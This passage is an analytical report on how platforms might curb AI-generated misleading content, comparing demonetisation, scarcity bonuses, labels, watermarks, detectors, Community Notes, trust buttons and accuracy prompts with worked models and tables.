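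A few per cent of users' time is still worth a lot of money to a large platform, and a platform that changes its ranking alone may lose users to rivals. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of Burton's co-authors, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* that a ranking that could improve discussion has little value "if users just leave the platform". Brady is more hopeful. He told Kellogg Insight that people have begun to use social media less and that pursuing short-term engagement may be reaching diminishing returns.

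The reply gate would be easy to install because it uses predictions that the ranker already makes. It also spares the company from ruling on what is true, which is probably its greatest attraction. Demoting sources has better evidence behind it but invites accusations of bias every time the company adds a publisher to the list. Facebook has changed its ranking of politics several times, so platforms can act when they see a reason. In 2021, its stated reason was that users had complained of too much political content, but few users complain about fakes they believe.

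Burton and colleagues think regulation may be necessary if platforms see other rankings as a threat to their business, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. A law that required a particular score would make that score fixed and public, so makers could adapt to it while the platform would need permission to respond. The tax on engagement that Germano and colleagues propose would let the company choose its score. Bluesky's approach needs no law, since anyone there can build a feed or switch to one. But a feed with a few thousand users gives makers almost no reason to change what they produce.

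## Would changes to payment, labels or corrections change what wins?

A platform can change which posts makers find worth copying without changing how it scores engagement. Refusing to pay for some videos lowers the maker's profit. Labeling content or asking people to think about accuracy may change how they respond. Correcting or removing a post shortens the time it has to spread.

### Which AI videos YouTube pays for

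YouTube shares revenue with channels that meet its rules. Revised guidance took effect on 16 July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). It does not ban AI-generated videos, but it lists three kinds of content that cannot earn money:

- Generic or repetitive videos, including AI content made from templates.
- "Unsatisfying or off-putting" videos, which rely on shock or emotional manipulation, such as endless animals in distress.
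- AI personas that pose as human experts on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics.

A YouTube spokesperson said the rules themselves had not changed, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). Any effect would therefore have to come from clearer wording or stricter enforcement.

Most of the guidance concerns repetition and bad taste. Falsehood comes up mainly in the ban on fake experts and in one example of off-putting content: realistic visuals that trick viewers into believing in a fake celebrity death or natural disaster. A channel that invents a different factory closure every day, with a new script and new pictures each time, might well comply with the rule against repetition.

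Losing pay also has to be very likely to deter someone whose videos cost almost nothing to make. In the earlier example, a generated video cost 10 cents and earned $2.50 on average. If YouTube withheld payment for a share of such videos, the maker would still profit until that share reached 96%. A person who puts $2 of work into each video and earns the same $2.50 would lose money if YouTube wrongly withheld payment for more than 20% of them. Careless enforcement could therefore drive out honest, expensive videos long before cheap generated ones.

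YouTube's penalties are harsher than this example assumes. Under YouTube's published policy before the July update, a channel could lose all its pay for a violation, and the company could withhold unpaid earnings. Its reviewers could not check every video, so they might focus on a channel's main theme, its newest videos and its most viewed ones. Checking the most viewed videos makes sense if the aim is to change selection, because other makers copy them.

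*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube went further in January 2026 and terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. The channels averaged about 294 million views each, so they had already reached a very large audience before YouTube removed them. Other makers had also had plenty of time to copy them.

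Some human creators who never appear in their videos have also complained that YouTube's campaign against slop penalises them even though they use no AI. Constantin writes that the recommender now favours hosts who appear on camera. If so, this is a weak test of honesty, since the makers of AI-scripted political videos were already offering presenters $26 a video. YouTube is also asking viewers to rate slop on a five-point scale, which has raised concerns about whether the ratings are accurate and whether Google will use them to train its own video models.

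In December 2026 YouTube stopped paying for fully AI-generated tracks out of its music subscription revenue. It said this would keep more of what fans pay going to human artists (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). Subscribers pay the same fee whatever they play, so a generated song mostly takes money from other songs. A generated video that keeps people watching, however, can bring in extra advertising revenue, so a platform has less reason to refuse it.

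*Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Snapchat has similarly stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, and that X has limited payments for AI deepfakes. Rules that cover only "fully" or "wholly" AI-generated content leave an obvious loophole, because a maker could add a hand-played guitar part to a generated song or a few seconds of real footage to a generated video.

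### Paying a bonus for scarce content

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, proposes a reward instead of a penalty, and the platform does not need to know who used AI. In this model, viewers want different versions of the same thing, such as pictures of different breeds of dog playing with a tennis ball. A creator can make their own preferred version by hand at a cost, or take whatever version a generator happens to produce, at no cost. Generators produce some versions too often and others too rarely. An item of version y earns its creator

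V(y) = (1 − γ)(p(y)/q(y))^α

where p(y) is how common demand for that version is, q(y) is how common the version is among the items on the platform, and γ is the platform's commission. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly scarcity raises earnings. The platform adds a flat bonus for every item whose earnings reach a threshold. Items that generators rarely produce are the most likely to qualify, so the bonus encourages people to make them by hand.

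The paper's simplest example can be worked out in full. Half the viewers want versions that the generator neglects, and it produces those versions only 10% of the time (a value chosen here for illustration). Let one unit of money be what an item earns its creator when supply matches demand, and let an item also cost one unit to make by hand. With α = 0.5, creators settle into these proportions, at which nobody gains by switching method:

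| | No bonus | Bonus of 0.65 for items that earn at least 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Items made by hand | 5% | 22% |
| Items that serve the neglected half of viewers | 14% | 30% |
| Earnings of such an item, before any bonus | 1.87 | 1.30 |

Most items still come from AI. Chaimanowong proves that some AI use remains in every equilibrium under such a bonus, and that no creator strictly prefers to work by hand. If many more people worked by hand, the neglected versions would no longer be scarce, and the extra earnings that justified the effort would disappear.

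A platform may not want to pay for this. Chaimanowong shows that a bonus can raise the platform's profit, but in this example, with a 45% commission, the bonuses would cost about four times the extra revenue they brought in. Even a very small bonus would pay for itself only if the platform kept more than about 64% of revenue, and Chaimanowong puts the usual commission at 30% to 45%.

The model covers variety but not truth, so an invented story about a company leaving California can qualify for the bonus when true ones run short. Each creator in the model also publishes only one item. Someone who generated a hundred could expect about ten to fall in the neglected half and qualify without extra effort.

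### Do labels change how people respond?

An AI label should hurt a fake photograph more than an honest illustration, because the fake depends on people taking it for real. But experiments on disclosure have mostly studied customers. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) reviews several of them. In one from 2019, customers responded to a chatbot much as they did to a human sales agent until they learned it was a chatbot, and then bought significantly less. A 2025 online experiment found that disclosure went against consumers' expectations and caused negative feelings. But with cloned voices, disclosure did not always reduce trust.

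These results suggest that a label can reduce reactions to AI content in general, which would also penalise accurate AI content. They are much weaker evidence about whether labels stop people from believing or sharing a false post. A 2023 study in the same review addresses that question more directly by testing news labels that resemble food nutrition labels. Their effect depended on readers' politics and style of thinking. Labelling some stories did not make unlabelled misinformation more credible.

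Labels can affect only the posts that carry them, and most of the AI-made misleading posts in Vincent and Crisan's sample had none. Suppose a label cuts a fake's reach by 30% and 17% of fakes have one, roughly the share in that sample. The average reach of fakes then falls by only 5%. If makers copy fakes in proportion to their reach, and also copy whether they are labelled, the labelled share falls from 17% to about 3% after five rounds, because unlabelled fakes reach more people and are copied more often.

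### When would a maker disclose?

Meta and YouTube require creators to label some AI content, while X, Reddit and Bluesky have no general requirement, according to Wu, Zhang and Mehra. Their model works out who would comply. A creator's payoff depends on the method:

No AI: (1 − r) − c

AI, disclosed: (1 − r)fv − δc

AI, hidden: (1 − r)[(1 − β)v + β(fkv − p)] − δc

Here r is the platform's commission, c the cost of working without AI and δc the lower cost of working with it. Human work has a quality of 1 and AI work a quality of v. AI work keeps a fraction f of its value once viewers see a label, and f varies evenly from 0 to 1 across creators. A detector catches hidden AI with probability β. A creator who is caught pays a penalty p, and viewers lose trust, which multiplies the value of the work by k.

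The table uses the values from the paper's figures (r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8) and assumes that AI work is as good as human work and costs half as much.

| | No duty to disclose | Duty without a penalty | Duty with a penalty of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 51% | 64% |
| AI, hidden | 60% (the detector labels some of it) | 26% | 0% |
| AI, disclosed | – | 23% | 36% |

A penalty of about a tenth of an item's revenue is enough here to stop creators from hiding their use of AI. The platform also earns about 5% more than it would without the duty to disclose AI use, because creators whose work loses most from a label stop using AI.

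In the model, a creator whose work would be worthless with an AI label can make it by hand instead. A maker of fakes can't take a real photograph of an event that never happened, so they must conceal the AI or give up. If generation is free and a label would destroy the fake's whole value, v, concealment is profitable unless the penalty exceeds v(1 − β)/β, where β is the share of fakes the detector catches. With v = 1, that threshold is 0.67 when the detector catches 60% of fakes, six times the penalty that deterred everyone else, and 1.5 when it catches only 40%. Taking away a whole channel's pay could be a penalty of that size, but removing one video probably would not be.

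Wu, Zhang and Mehra find that disclosure benefits the platform only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. As AI improves, the penalty that is best for the platform falls, eventually to zero. A platform seeking to maximize profit would therefore relax enforcement as fakes became more convincing. Disclosure also reduces creators' total profit in the model. The model assumes that people wrongly accused of using AI can clear their names free of charge, which the complaints on YouTube suggest is too optimistic.

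The European Union's AI Act takes part of this decision away from platforms. Companies that provide generators must mark their output in a form software can read. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that they did, though this duty is lighter for art and satire. The version adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but the European Commission later proposed more time for generators already on the market.

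Marking at the source is more promising than the duty to disclose because it does not rely on the maker's honesty. But Chaimanowong notes that editing an image or taking a screenshot can remove some kinds of mark. A content farm abroad may ignore the duty to disclose as easily as it ignores a platform's rules.

### Detectors fall behind

If synthetic content has no label or mark, a platform has to recognise it from the content itself. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three general-purpose AI models on about 21,700 images that X users had flagged. Half were AI-generated and half were miscaptioned real pictures. The table gives the share of AI images that four of the six systems caught.

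| System | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 (general-purpose) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general-purpose) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

The false alarm rate on real pictures stayed fairly steady, so the systems got worse mainly because they missed more of the newer fakes. The researchers did not retrain any of the systems, and a platform that kept its detector up to date should do better. Gemma's results may be too high, since the researchers also used Gemma to help sort the images into categories.

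The most accurate system overall, GPT-5-mini, was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 55% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. On a feed where one image in ten is AI-generated, it would flag about 19 of every 100 images. Nearly 14 of those would be real, so no platform could fairly withhold pay on that evidence alone.

Specialised detectors and general-purpose models fail on different pictures. All three specialised detectors missed an image of the pope with a rainbow flag, which had few technical traces. The general-purpose models caught it, perhaps because the scene was implausible. The specialised detectors caught another image, apparently meant to show Joe Biden, that the general-purpose models missed. Combining the two types might help for a while. But a maker can run a hundred variants through any public detector and post one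 that passes, so detection adds a new kind of selection in favour of fakes that detectors miss.

### Corrections that come after the audience

Community Notes avoids some of these problems because people check the claim as well as the picture, but it is slow. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the median time before someone wrote a first note was 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos on X and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned videos. Readers don't see a note until raters approve it, which adds to the delay.

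How much this delay matters depends on how quickly a post's audience fades. If exposure declines exponentially with a time constant of τ hours, the share of the first day's exposure that has passed after t hours is

(1 − e^(−t/τ))/(1 − e^(−24/τ))

With τ = 6, about 86% of the first day's audience has already seen the post by the time the median first note appears. With τ = 24, the share is 59%. These figures are illustrative because the study did not measure how exposure fades. With τ = 6, the note would have to be visible to readers within about four hours to reach half of the first day's audience.

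This may explain two results that seem to conflict. In internal tests during the pilot, people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the misleading post. A later analysis of the full launch found no significant reduction in engagement with misleading posts. Chrysidis and colleagues, who cite both results, think notes probably arrive too late. If a note appears after 11.3 hours and cuts the remaining exposure by 30%, it removes only about 4% of the first day's total. At most 36% of the AI-generated videos with a proposed note got a visible one, so the average reduction across all of them would be about 1.5%. An effect that small would be easy to miss, and the maker would see nearly as many views as before and have no reason to change anything.

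Once someone had written a note, raters reached a verdict on 36% of AI-generated videos, compared with 30% of miscaptioned videos, and fewer notes were needed. Many note-writers cite answers from AI systems, most often Grok. Those answers will become less useful as evidence if such systems keep missing more fakes, as Grok 4.1 Fast did on newer images.

The supply of notes is another limit. Research reviewed by Chrysidis and colleagues found that the most active 10% of contributors write about 58% of notes, and that only around 11.5% of proposed notes are published. Generators can increase the number of fakes much faster than X can recruit volunteers this active. Language models could also draft notes, but people would still have to rate them.

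### Rewarding trust instead of popularity

Ordinary users learn from likes what to post next, so researchers have tested changing what gets rewarded. In simulations of Facebook, some participants were rewarded for sharing interesting posts, whether or not they were accurate, and went on to share more misinformation that was interesting. Other participants received "trusts" from a button next to the usual like button. They increasingly shared accurate posts, even dull ones, and shared less misinformation. The effect was stronger after 80 posts than after 16.

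People also seemed able to use the trust button sensibly. They gave more trusts to accurate posts than to inaccurate ones, and politics influenced their trusts less than their likes. The button is promising because it changes what posters find rewarding without requiring the platform to judge whether any claim is true.

However, the participants who learned to share accurately received trusts because their posts were accurate. On a real platform, trusts would come from viewers, and a convincing fake could earn as many as a real photograph. A content farm could also ask for them, just as the AI-generated soldiers ask viewers to press "follow". The trust button would probably work best against posts that people already suspect are false but share because they are entertaining. No major platform had adopted one by early 2026, so its effect on people who make fakes is unknown.

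Accuracy prompts ask people to consider whether a headline is true before they share it. People who see them get better at telling true headlines from false ones and say they would share fewer false ones. The evidence that prompts change what people actually share is less consistent, and researchers have mainly shown that the effect lasts through a single session. Prompts also cannot help someone who considers a fake carefully and still believes it is real.

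### Comparing the measures

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence and calculations above, since no experiment has compared these measures with one another.

| Measure | Likely effect on what makers copy | Cost to honest makers | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding pay from whole channels | Large for makers who want money, if enforcement is reliable | High when reviewers make mistakes | Moderate: vary the template, hire a presenter, open new channels |
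| Bonus for scarce content | More variety, with no clear effect on truth | Low | Easy: generate many items and collect on the hits |
| Labels added by makers | Small, and may favour makers who don't label | Moderate, since honest AI users lose reach | Very easy: leave the label off |
| Marks added by generators | Potentially large if platforms read and display them | Moderate | Easy for marks that a screenshot removes |
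| Detectors | Moderate at first, then shrinking without retraining | High, because of false alarms | Easy: test variants before posting |
| Community Notes | Small at the present speed | Low | Fairly hard to influence, but makers can profit before a note appears |
| Trust button | Possibly large for recognisable falsehoods | Low | Moderate: make the fake convincing or ask for trusts |
| Accuracy prompts | Small | Very low | Nothing to evade if the fake is convincing |

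Corrections could do more if they were combined with delayed payment. A correction that arrives after 11 hours misses most of the audience, but it comes well before the poster is paid. Under the older version of its policy, YouTube could delay payments by up to 90 days while it investigated a violation. A platform with a similar policy could hold a post's earnings for a week and cancel them if raters approved a correction.

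Cancelling pay only for corrected posts would not be enough to make the videos unprofitable. On X, roughly 29% of AI-generated videos with a proposed note seem to get one that raters find helpful. In the earlier example, losing the pay for 29% of videos would cut the average from $2.50 to about $1.77, still far above the 10 cents each video cost. If one approved correction cancelled pay for the whole account, a maker with ten such videos would have about a 97% chance of losing all their pay, assuming the outcomes for each video were independent.

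Honest accounts would need some protection from such a strict rule. With a 1% chance of a mistaken correction per video, an honest account with a hundred videos would have a 63% chance of losing its pay. Requiring three corrections would reduce that to about 8%, while an account with a hundred noted fakes would still almost certainly lose its pay. Makers who earn from their own websites, or whose sponsors pay them for influence, would lose little under either rule.
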